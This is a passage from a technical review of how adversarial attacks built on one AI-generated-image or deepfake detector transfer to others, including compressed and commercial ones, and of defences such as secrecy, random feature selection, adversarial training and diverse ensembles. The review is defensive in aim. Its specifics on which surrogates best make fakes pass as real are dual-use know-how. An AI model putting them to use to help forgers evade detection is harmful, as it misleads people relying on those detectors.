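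The benchmark's "attack success rate" is the percentage by which the target's AUC falls, so it isn't comparable with the success rates in earlier sections. For example, if the AUC drops from 90% to 45%, the success rate is 50%. The attacks altered fake images to look real and real images to look fake. The table gives this rate at a budget of 16/255. The first four columns are CNN targets and the last three are CLIP-based.

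| Source | ResNet-50 | Corvi | ConvNeXt | Patch CNN | UnivFD | RINE | DRCT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 93.3 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 7.3 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| Corvi | 99.3 | – | 90.8 | 59.4 | 9.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 7.7 | – | 34.5 | 3.4 | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Patch CNN | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 | – | 4.3 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| UnivFD | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 28.6 | – | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| RINE | 3.8 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 77.6 | – | 89.3 |
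| DRCT-CLIP | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | – |

Averaging these results by family, and doing the same for the larger budget, gives the following.

| Source → target | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based → CLIP-based | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| CNN → CNN | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| CLIP-based → CNN | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| CNN → CLIP-based | 14.5 | 18.7 |

Attacks transferred reliably among the three CLIP-based detectors, which share an architecture and all build on CLIP's pretrained weights. This result fits the prediction that detectors inherit shared weaknesses from pretraining, but it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture.

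The CNN average combines two very different sets of results. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 and Corvi, which have closely related designs, transferred well to every other CNN. Attacks built on the ConvNeXt lowered the AUC of the other CNNs by 15.3% on average and that of the CLIP-based detectors by 15.8%, so they transferred no better to CNNs than to CLIP-based detectors. This agrees with the 60-detector study, in which sharing a backbone mattered far more than sharing a family. Transfer was also one-sided, since attacks built on Corvi severely degraded the ConvNeXt's performance but attacks built on the ConvNeXt hardly affected Corvi.

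Shared training images explain little of this pattern. In the benchmark, the ResNet-50, Corvi, UnivFD and the patch network were all retrained on the same image collection, yet attacks built on the first two barely affected UnivFD. Attacks built on Corvi did work on the ConvNeXt, which kept its original weights from training on other images.

*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) tested four CNN detectors and four based on CLIP, and also found that attacks often fail to transfer between the two families. Attacks always fooled the detector they were made on, but across families they succeeded less than 46% of the time at a strength of 8 brightness levels, and less than 64% at 16. CNN detectors were prone to accept fakes as real, which is what a forger wants, while CLIP-based detectors were more prone to call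 real images fake, and only when the distortion was strong. *RAID* combines both kinds of error in one AUC, so its figures do not show how many fakes would pass as real.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested four detectors trained on fakes from the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attacks made against DRCT-CLIP lowered UnivFD's AUC from 91.4% to 18.0%. Attacks made against Corvi lowered the ConvNeXt detector's AUC from 85.6% to 0.7%, but attacks made against the ConvNeXt detector lowered Corvi's only from 85.4% to 76.4%.

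One attack did transfer between families. Attacks made using DRCT-CLIP lowered the ConvNeXt's AUC to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for those made using UnivFD. DRCT-CLIP and the ConvNeXt were both trained with DRCT, a method that pairs real images with versions reconstructed by a diffusion model. This shared training might explain the difference, but *RAID* gives little support for that explanation. In its tests, attacks made using RINE, which does not use DRCT, harmed the ConvNeXt's performance slightly more than those made using DRCT-CLIP.

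The larger budgets in *RAID* allow noticeable changes to an image. If every pixel moved by the full amount, the PSNR would be about 24 dB at 16/255 and 18 dB at 32/255. The average SSIM was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and *RAID* does not call the changes imperceptible. The larger budgets were also unnecessary within the CLIP family, where the average fall was already 89.0% at 8/255. Between families, doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 added only four or five points.

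### Attacks on every detector except the target

An attacker who does not know the target's family can attack several kinds of detector together. For each target, *RAID* attacked the average loss of the other six detectors. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the target's AUC fell by between 54.7% and 97.6%, with a mean drop of 81.7%. At 32/255, the mean drop was 88.7%. The patch network was the most resistant target at both budgets.

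For six of the seven targets at 16/255, however, the best single source did more damage than all six sources together. Corvi alone lowered the ResNet-50's AUC by 99.3%, while the ensemble lowered it by 73.5%. The less useful sources evidently pulled the attack away from the direction that worked best on this target. An attacker who can't tell which single source would work best is still better off with an ensemble.

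Every ensemble also included detectors from the same family as its target. When the target was UnivFD, the surrogates included two other CLIP-based detectors, and when it was Corvi, they included the ResNet-50. The test therefore never excludes the target's whole family. Attacking the four CNNs together and testing the result on the three CLIP-based detectors would show whether combining surrogates can make attacks transfer between families.

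The released benchmark gives some indication of whether attacks transfer to current detectors. Its images come from an attack on all seven detectors and were tested on nine others. Four of these were classifiers trained for the study on pretrained encoders, and five were recent detectors developed independently.

| Detectors | Number | Fall in AUC at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original seven, each left out in turn | 7 | 54.7 to 97.6 |
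| Classifiers trained for the study | 4 | 12.6 to 27.7 |
| AIDE, Effort and DDD | 3 | 20.0 to 24.9 |
| DDA | 1 | 62.9 |
| OmniAID | 1 | 81.1 |

The nine results average 31.1%, compared with 81.7% for the original seven, even though the attack had an extra surrogate. Random noise within the same limits lowered the original detectors' AUC by 9.8% to 15.9%, and the attack lowered the AUC of three of the four classifiers trained for the study by amounts in that range. The benchmark reports no noise test on the nine detectors, so ordinary distortion may account for part of the smaller falls. The results for DDA and OmniAID show that transfer to an independently developed detector can still be severe.

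The Common Weakness Attack, which is designed for ensembles, transferred better than PGD at lower distortion. At 8/255, it lowered the AUC of the left-out detectors by 85.7%, compared with 70.6% for PGD. At 32/255, the two reductions were within a point of each other.

Mavali and colleagues also built attacks on ensembles that excluded the target detector, but their results are hard to interpret because the paper reports conflicting figures. The average AUC after the attack is 0.1% in the main table and 14.0% in the text. The gap is widest for Corvi, at 0% in the table and 50.3% in the text. Attacks built on single detectors had left Corvi's AUC at 61% to 76%. A direct attack on Corvi would produce an AUC of zero, so the figure in the text is more plausible for an attack that excluded it.

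### Transfer among reconstruction-based detectors

A reconstruction-based detector measures how well a generative model can reproduce an image instead of relying on learned traces. This calculation is differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient back to the pixels. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE², a detector that measures errors in the compressed representation. They prepared a version of each detector for each of four image generators. Direct attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all 12 versions to nearly zero.

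The study then tested two kinds of mismatch separately. In one test, the source and target used the same detection method but were trained on images from different generators, and attacks still fooled the target in almost every case. In the other, the training images matched but the detection methods differed, and the attacks again transferred across all four generators. The researchers think this happened because all three methods rely on reconstruction error.

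When the method changed and the generator usually changed too, average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0% for every pair of methods. This is about what random guessing would score, since half of the test images were real. According to Jiang and colleagues, the detectors put nearly every image in the same class, which gives about 50% accuracy whichever class it is. A forger benefits only if that class is "real", because the fakes then go undetected.

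To find each detector's default class, the researchers tested it on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE classified all of them as real, whichever generator it was set up for, while the DIRE detector trained on images from the generator ADM classified all of them as fake. This evidence is indirect because attacked photographs may not behave like pure noise. Reporting the share of attacked fakes that each target detector classified as real would provide direct evidence.

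The signal these detectors measure is faint, which helps explain why they fail. If $\phi(x)$ is the reconstruction error that the detector extracts from image $x$, the relative effect of an attack is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the error by almost as much as the original signal. In most settings, attacks transferred between generators changed the error less than direct attacks but more than random noise. On images from the generator FLUX, noise alone left DIRE and LaRE² about 85% and 75% accurate, respectively, so random damage to the image does not fully explain the transferred attacks' effect there.

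Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested the forger's case more directly by altering only fakes. They studied AEROBLADE and two later detectors, HFI and RDD, none of which has a trained classifier to attack. The detectors can try several autoencoders and keep the smallest error. In AEROBLADE's case, the score is

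$$\Delta(x) = \min_i \, d\big(x, D_i(E_i(x))\big),$$

where $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the encoder and decoder of autoencoder $i$ and $d$ measures the visible difference. A fake passes as real only if every autoencoder reconstructs it badly, so an attack built on one autoencoder has to transfer to the others.

One version of the attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value, and the other directly increases the difference between the image and its reconstruction. With a single autoencoder, the second version amounts to attacking AEROBLADE's score, which is also an LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction. The researchers did not tailor either version to a particular detector, and they tested the same altered images on all three detectors. Detection generally became no better than guessing at perturbation sizes of 3/255 or 4/255.

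Attacks built on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also worked against detectors using either of the other two. Detectors using only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder tended to keep the highest AUC whichever autoencoder the attack targeted. With the other two, a detector was weakest when the attack targeted its own autoencoder. The experiments used 300 fake and 100 real images, so small differences between autoencoders may not be reliable.

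How visible these changes appear depends on the measure of image quality. At 3/255, the average SSIM was about 0.96, which suggests a close match to the original. LPIPS, for which lower is better, was about 0.24 for the encoder attack, the same as the average in *RAID* at 16/255, and about 0.38 for the reconstruction attack. The reconstruction attack maximises an LPIPS distance as part of its objective, so its LPIPS score may overstate how visible the changes are to a person.

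### Transfer between reconstruction-based and CNN detectors

Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether attacks transfer between reconstruction-based detectors and ordinary CNNs. Jiang and colleagues used only reconstruction-based methods. Demchenko and colleagues warn that their attacks may not work on detectors with trained classifiers, and they leave the search for images that fool both kinds of detector to future work. They also mention a 2025 evaluation of AEROBLADE by Diao and colleagues, which used an attack built on a CNN, but don't report its results.

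Attacks may transfer mainly from CNN detectors to AEROBLADE. An attack on a CNN adds a fine pattern that an autoencoder may not reproduce, and a larger reconstruction error makes AEROBLADE more likely to classify the image as real. There is no similar reason to expect an attack designed to increase that error to remove the traces a CNN uses, and it might add new ones. A simple experiment could test both directions on the same fakes, with random noise of equal strength for comparison.

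### Compression, resizing and re-upload

Websites often shrink and recompress uploaded images, which can erase an attack but can also erase the traces a detector needs. A fair test therefore compares attacked and unattacked images after the same processing.

Saving the attacked images in *RAID* as PNG files, which round pixel values to whole numbers but lose nothing else, changed the AUC by at most one percentage point. Rounding therefore hinders these attacks less than it did the faint attacks of 2018. JPEG compression at quality 75 had a larger effect, which differed between families. The table gives the fall in AUC at 16/255 after the attack on all detectors except the target.

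| Target | No compression (%) | JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| Corvi | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 78.2 | 73.9 |
| Patch CNN | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| UnivFD | 86.5 | 45.2 |
| RINE | 94.3 | 67.2 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 97.6 | 55.3 |

After JPEG compression, the attack still seems to work on CNN detectors but to be much weaker against CLIP-based ones. The benchmark compares both columns with the AUC on clean, uncompressed images, so the second column also includes any damage from JPEG itself. CNN detectors rely more on fine detail, so compression alone could account for some of their drop in AUC. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels weakened the attack on every target, but it also discarded 15 of every 16 pixels.

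Mavali and colleagues provide the missing comparison. Their medium setting imitates ordinary processing on social media by shrinking images to 75% of their original size and applying JPEG compression at quality 50. Their high setting imitates severe processing or repeated sharing by combining blur, shrinking to half size, JPEG compression at quality 20 and added noise. The table shows the average AUC in per cent.

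| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| PGD, one source | 48.8 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Universal pattern | 7.6 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.1 | 16.4 | 50.0 |
| Ensemble with random transformations | 0.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |

PGD lowered the detectors' AUC by 38.7 points without processing, 22.5 points after medium processing and 10.1 after high processing. The attack weakened as processing increased, but the detectors also became less useful on unattacked images. All the rows below PGD come from ensembles that supposedly excluded the target, so the doubt about the paper's main table applies to them too.

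The single-source results show the same difference between families as *RAID*. After medium processing, the ConvNeXt's AUC was still only 5.5% under Corvi's attack, compared with 80.4% on unattacked images, so JPEG alone cannot explain the drop. DRCT-CLIP's attack on UnivFD lost most of its effect, and UnivFD's AUC rose from 18.0% to 61.5%.

Adding random transformations, including resizing, while building the attack made it the most resistant to processing. *RAID* predicts that such transformations reduce transfer to unseen detectors. Results from Mavali and colleagues, and from Neekhara and colleagues on deepfake videos, suggest that they increase it, though in both cases the more successful attack also distorted the images more.

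For the training-free detectors, Demchenko and colleagues found that light JPEG compression slightly improved detection of attacked fakes because it disturbed the attack. Stronger compression made real and generated images harder to separate, which outweighed this benefit. Mild blur had a similar effect.

All of this processing was simulated. Mavali and colleagues explain that testing on live platforms would generally break their terms of service, and that platforms can change their processing without notice, so nobody could repeat the test. *RAID* cites collections of fakes shared on real platforms, but researchers assembled them to study ordinary processing, not attacks. These studies therefore provide no direct measurement of how many attacked images still fool a detector after one or more real uploads.

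### Commercial detectors

Two studies tested transferred attacks on commercial detectors, using small samples. *RAID* tested two services on 50 fakes, before and after the attack. One service detected 66% of the fakes before the attack and none after it. The other detected 60% before and 44% after, a difference of eight images. Both correctly classified all 50 unaltered real images.

Mavali and colleagues tested the second of these services on 200 images, 100 from each of two datasets. Its average AUC was 98.9% on clean images and 76.6% after an attack at 8/255 built on all four of their detectors together. The company confirmed the results. The service probably did much better on clean images here than in *RAID* because the pictures were different. *RAID* used small crops of fakes that its makers had compressed to match the real images.

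On one of the two datasets, a forger would have gained less from the attack than the AUC suggests. At the threshold the company recommends, the service still caught 82.0% of attacked fakes but recognised only 69.4% of attacked real images as real. When the attack had half the budget, the service caught only 72.0% of the fakes. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong adversarial noise can look like a trace of generation. If so, an attack can become easier to detect as it gets stronger.

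Neither study tested these services with random noise as strong as the attacks, or with attacked images that had also been compressed and resized. The companies do not disclose their networks or training data, so the results cannot show which similarities made the attacks transfer. Both studies also submitted images one at a time through public interfaces. A platform that moderates uploads may combine a detector with other evidence, such as the account's history or earlier copies of the picture, and neither study measured how often an attacked image would pass such a system.

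## What can the designers of detectors do about transfer?

### Keeping the detector secret

Keeping a detector's weights secret helps because it prevents direct attacks, which nearly always succeed against forensic networks. Secrecy does not always protect against transferred attacks, however. One of the commercial detectors in *RAID* caught no fakes after such an attack.

Early results suggested that this might be enough protection, since most of the 2018 attacks failed on every network except their source. In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) found that even a small difference between networks can stop an attack. They kept a detector's convolutional layers and retrained only its final layers, on a subset of the original training images. GCnet's resizing detector, retrained this way, still caught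 89.8% of the patches that PGD had altered to fool the original. But BSnet's retrained resizing detector caught only 0.6% of the patches altered by I-FGSM. The attacks were also mild, since I-FGSM stopped as soon as the source network misclassified the patch, and the PSNR was often above 60 dB.

Secrecy protects much less against an attacker who has many source networks. In the 60-detector study, the best source for each image fooled the target more often than not, even when sources with the target's backbone were excluded. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) attacked object classifiers with 11 methods and 24 public networks. Without access to the target's weights, the most damaging pairing of method and network cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 0.0% on ImageNet. The public networks were presumably trained on the same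 images as the target, an advantage that an attacker may not have against a private forensic detector.

Sitawarin and colleagues think secrecy is not enough on its own but is worth keeping. They also recommend returning only a class, without a confidence score, and monitoring for suspicious series of queries. These measures hinder attackers who work by trial and error, which leaves transfer as the main threat.

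### Making the detector unlike public ones

A designer can also remove the similarities that help attacks transfer. Changing the output classes may help, since Zhao and Stamm's attacks seldom transferred between versions of a network with different classes. Keeping the architecture private would help against some attacks more than others. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a shared backbone helped AutoAttack most, while shared pretraining helped CW-EOT most. A designer who changes the architecture but still pretrains on ImageNet therefore remains exposed, because the attacker can choose an attack like CW-EOT.

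Designers who avoid public pretrained networks give up features that help detectors recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators. UnivFD owes this ability largely to CLIP's features, and few designers could train an encoder of that quality privately. Changing a detector's architecture also does little to prevent transfer if the new detector measures the same thing as the old one. Demchenko and colleagues fooled three detectors with the same altered fakes because all three rely on reconstruction error.

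### Choosing features at random

In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) proposed using a secret key to choose which features a detector uses. An attacker who doesn't know which features were chosen attacks a detector that uses all the available features.

Choosing a detector's features at random works best against attacks that barely cross the source detector's boundary. Suppose the source detector adds up 100 features, each of which scores +1 on an edited image, and flags the image if the total is positive. An attack changes the ten most fragile features to −10 each, so the total is 90 − 100 = −10 and the image passes. A second detector adds up only 30 of the features, chosen at random. It catches the image if no more than two of its features were altered, which happens about 37% of the time. If the attack lowers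 the ten features to −19 each, the second detector catches the image only if it uses at most one of them, and the chance of that is about 14%.

Barni and colleagues applied the idea to CNNs. They took the features produced by the last convolutional stage (1,728 for BSnet and 3,200 for GCnet), selected some at random and trained a new classifier on them. They repeated this 50 times for each number of features. The table gives accuracy in per cent with all the features and with 30 of them. The L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest change that fools the source network.

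| Detector | Features | No attack | PGD | I-FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSnet, resizing | all | 98.0 | 31.5 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| BSnet, resizing | 30 | 97.0 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| BSnet, median | all | 99.0 | 81.9 | 4.3 | 39.7 |
| BSnet, median | 30 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 30.8 | 56.1 |
| GCnet, resizing | all | 100 | 89.8 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| GCnet, resizing | 30 | 92.7 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
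| GCnet, median | all | 99.7 | 85.2 | 13.7 | 71.3 |
| GCnet, median | 30 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 30.0 | 79.6 |

Where attacks had transferred well, random selection usually raised accuracy on attacked images by 16 to 43 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by one to two points. It added little where retraining had already blocked most attacks, and it made every result worse for GCnet's resizing detector.

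The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. An attacker who knew the method but not the key could train many detectors with different random selections and attack their average. This is similar to expectation over transformation, which averages over random transformations. Barni and colleagues mention this attack but leave it to future work.

Randomising among trained networks can also do worse than training one network against several sources of attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four object classifiers, each against attacks from a different public network. The best random choice among the four had an expected accuracy under attack of 73.0%. A single classifier trained against all four sources reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the source of the attack.

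### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows a network attacked images with their correct labels. In its standard form, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two, so the attack adapts as the network improves.

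Sitawarin and colleagues leave out the inner maximisation. They build each attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ on a public network, so it does not depend on $\theta$, and minimise the sum of the losses on $x$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$. This prepares a network only for transferred attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy much less than conventional adversarial training does. On ImageNet, their classifier was 78.6% accurate on clean images and 63.0% accurate under the worst public attack. The best conventional adversarially trained network with the same architecture scored 63.0% and 36.2%. Their method assumes that attackers cannot train networks of their own. That assumption is doubtful in forensics, because researchers playing the attacker have often done so.

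In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas also prepared the attacked images in advance. These images made up 20% of the training data for five deepfake detectors. The table gives the average success rate of PGD, FGSM and FPBA in per cent. All the training images came from FaceForensics++ (FF++), so the Celeb-DF columns show the effect of changing only the test images.

| Attacked images used in training | FF++, same architecture | FF++, different architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, different architecture |
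|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, built on own architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, built on several architectures | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FGSM, built on own architecture | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On FF++, the most varied training reduced transfer between architectures from 68.7% to 6.2%, while the AUC on clean images fell only from 95.4% to 94.3%. But on Celeb-DF, most kinds of training made the attacks more successful.

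The researchers also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. The table compares these detectors with undefended ones.

| Test attack | Training | FF++, same architecture | FF++, different architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | undefended | 99.6 | 89.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| PGD | FGSM and FPBA | 29.7 | 39.5 | 68.1 | 72.9 |
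| FGSM | undefended | 71.7 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| FGSM | PGD and FPBA | 29.7 | 38.9 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| FPBA | undefended | 85.8 | 59.9 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| FPBA | PGD and FGSM | 35.7 | 39.9 | 64.1 | 66.2 |

Some protection carried over to the unfamiliar attack on FF++, but all six of the attack's success rates on Celeb-DF rose. The researchers suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the attack patterns in their training data.

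Ordinary errors could also explain part of the rise. The success rate includes images that a detector would have misclassified without an attack, and the training may have made such errors more common on Celeb-DF. The improvement in AUC on clean Celeb-DF images, from 79.8% to at least 81.7%, does not rule this out, because AUC does not measure errors at a particular decision threshold.

The paper's attack mitigation rate, the proportional fall in attack success, can also mislead. For detectors trained on PGD, the rate is +10.3% on Celeb-DF with the same architecture, although average attack success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Averaging proportions probably caused this discrepancy. For example, if one attack's success falls from 20% to 10% and another's rises from 80% to 100%, the average mitigation rate is +12.5%, although average success rises from 50% to 55%.

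The test attacks always targeted the undefended detectors, even in the columns for the same architecture, so the results don't show how well the defended detectors would resist an attacker who had trained a similar one.

In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that six detectors of generated images stayed at about 50% accuracy or lower after several forms of adversarial training, with or without an attack. A ResNet-50 trained in the same way to distinguish dogs from cats did not have this problem. In the detector of generated images, the learned features carried almost no information about whether an image was real.

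Faint traces can make this collapse unavoidable under the min-max objective. Suppose an edited patch and its original differ by at most 16 brightness levels at every pixel, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to eight. The attacker can move both patches to the midpoint between them, where any detector must give them the same answer. No detector can then classify both correctly under attack, and a detector minimizes its worst-case loss by assigning each a probability of 50%. Training on attacked images made in advance avoids this problem, which may be why the five deepfake detectors did not collapse. The min-max method does not always fail. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) used it on a detector that kept an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real images) of 98%.

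### Combining detectors that differ

A designer can run several detectors and flag an image if any of them does. This gains little if the detectors share a weakness. Suppose $n$ detectors have gradients of equal length $\|g\|$ and the same margin $\gamma$. If the gradients are identical, a step of length $\gamma/\|g\|$ fools all of them, however many there are. If they are perpendicular, the attacker must add a separate step for each, and the shortest successful change has length

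$$\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\gamma}{\|g\|}.$$

The step an attack needs grows with the square root of the number of detectors, so four detectors double it and sixteen quadruple it. The number of perpendicular directions that work also falls in proportion to the number of detectors. Tramèr and colleagues' bound, for example, drops from 25 such directions against one detector to six against four.

The vote also increases false alarms. If each of four detectors independently flags 2% of real photographs, together they flag 7.8%.

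Hooda and colleagues tried to keep detectors from sharing weaknesses by giving each one different inputs. Generated images carry traces throughout the frequency spectrum, and about 6% of the frequencies are enough for good detection. The researchers divided the frequencies among four ResNet-50 detectors, without overlap, and trained each detector adversarially. The most successful of six attacks fooled this ensemble on 28% of images, compared with 93% for a single detector trained on the whole spectrum. Average precision fell from 98% to 93%. Two earlier ensembles, each with three different architectures working on the same pixels, failed completely against at least one attack. These attacks used up to 50,000 queries per image, so the results measure transfer only indirectly.

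Another approach is to train the detectors to have dissimilar gradients. For each pair of networks, *TRS* adds the following penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos\theta_{ij}| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \leq r}\big(\|\nabla \ell_i(\hat{x})\| + \|\nabla \ell_j(\hat{x})\|\big).$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the networks' loss gradients. The absolute value pushes the gradients towards right angles rather than opposite directions, which would make the networks' predictions contradict each other. The other term limits how steep the gradients can get within a distance $r$ of the image, which makes the networks smoother.

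Both the angle penalty and the smoothness term matter. On handwritten digits, under a direct PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, an ensemble trained with only the angle penalty had 0.0% accuracy, while the full method reached 93.0%. Against transferred attacks with a budget of 0.4, the full method kept more than 85% accuracy, and the next best method kept 20.2%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the full method kept just over 25% at a budget of 0.06. The smoothness term may be harder to use in forensics, because a detector needs a steep function to separate images that differ only by a faint trace.

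*DVERGE* (2020) trains an ensemble's members to have different fragile features. Adding members then improved accuracy more than it did with ADP, an older method that encourages diverse outputs. Under direct attack with a small perturbation, going from three members to eight raised accuracy from 37.4% to 56.5% with DVERGE, but only from 9.3% to 12.7% with ADP.

Ensemble members trained to resist one another's attacks can still be fragile individually. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested ensembles made with all three methods and found that no member was robust on its own. It then used each ensemble as a defence that picks one member at random for each image. An attack suited to this arrangement consistently did more damage than a standard one, by large margins for *TRS* and *DVERGE*.

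### Attackers who know the defence

Forensic defences also look weaker when the attacker can adapt to them. The 2026 paper *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* tests SpInShield, a defended video detector, against an attacker with access to the whole system and its training objectives. The attack adjusts the strength of different frequencies separately for each video, and it reduced SpInShield's performance from 93.3% on clean videos to 66.01%.

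Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM that works on an existing detector without retraining it. Direct attacks tend to make a detector's confidence unusually high, while some query-based attacks leave it unusually low. TRIM sets limits on confidence and reverses the detector's answer for any image outside them. An attacker who knows this can aim for a normal level of confidence, so TRIM also blurs, crops and flips the image at random, and reverses the answer if the output changes too much. But an attacker could exploit these reversals by raising the detector's confidence that a fake is fake until TRIM changes the answer to "real". Transferred attacks may also escape the confidence check, because the attacker hasn't optimised them against this detector.

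*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) gives six detectors extra statistical features that do not depend on an image's content. It reports better robustness without adversarial training, but the method takes a lot of computing power and training time. An attacker who knows about these features could build them into the surrogates, so a full test needs to include surrogates that have them.

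### What a credible test should report

If an attack from one source network fails, the source may just have been a poor match for the target. A credible test needs attacks built on several sources, both separately and together, including some that share the target's backbone, pretraining or training data. It should also use a separately trained copy of the defended detector as a source, as *DVERGE* does. Designers should attack the detector directly too, since a direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one. One ADP ensemble was 4.9% accurate under direct attack but only 0.4% accurate under transfer, which suggests that the defence was hiding useful gradients from the direct attack without removing the weakness.

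Designers should compare attacks at equal measured distortion in the finished images, because attacks with the same budget often distort images by different amounts. Testing with random noise of the same strength shows how much of the effect comes from image damage alone. The success rate should count only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack. *TRS* defines transfer more strictly, requiring that both the source and target models were correct before the attack.

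Designers should report the worst case alongside the average. After the most varied training in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacks built on the target's own architecture succeeded 5.2% of the time on average, but the FPBA attack still fooled the detector SPSL 21.36% of the time. Sitawarin and colleagues report the result for the most damaging combination of source model and attack method, which is the figure a designer needs if attackers can choose well.

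Finally, designers should report accuracy on unattacked images at the threshold the detector will use, and list false alarms separately. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 uploaded images are fake. If a defence raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the number of real images flagged rises from 99 to 297, almost three times the number of fakes.
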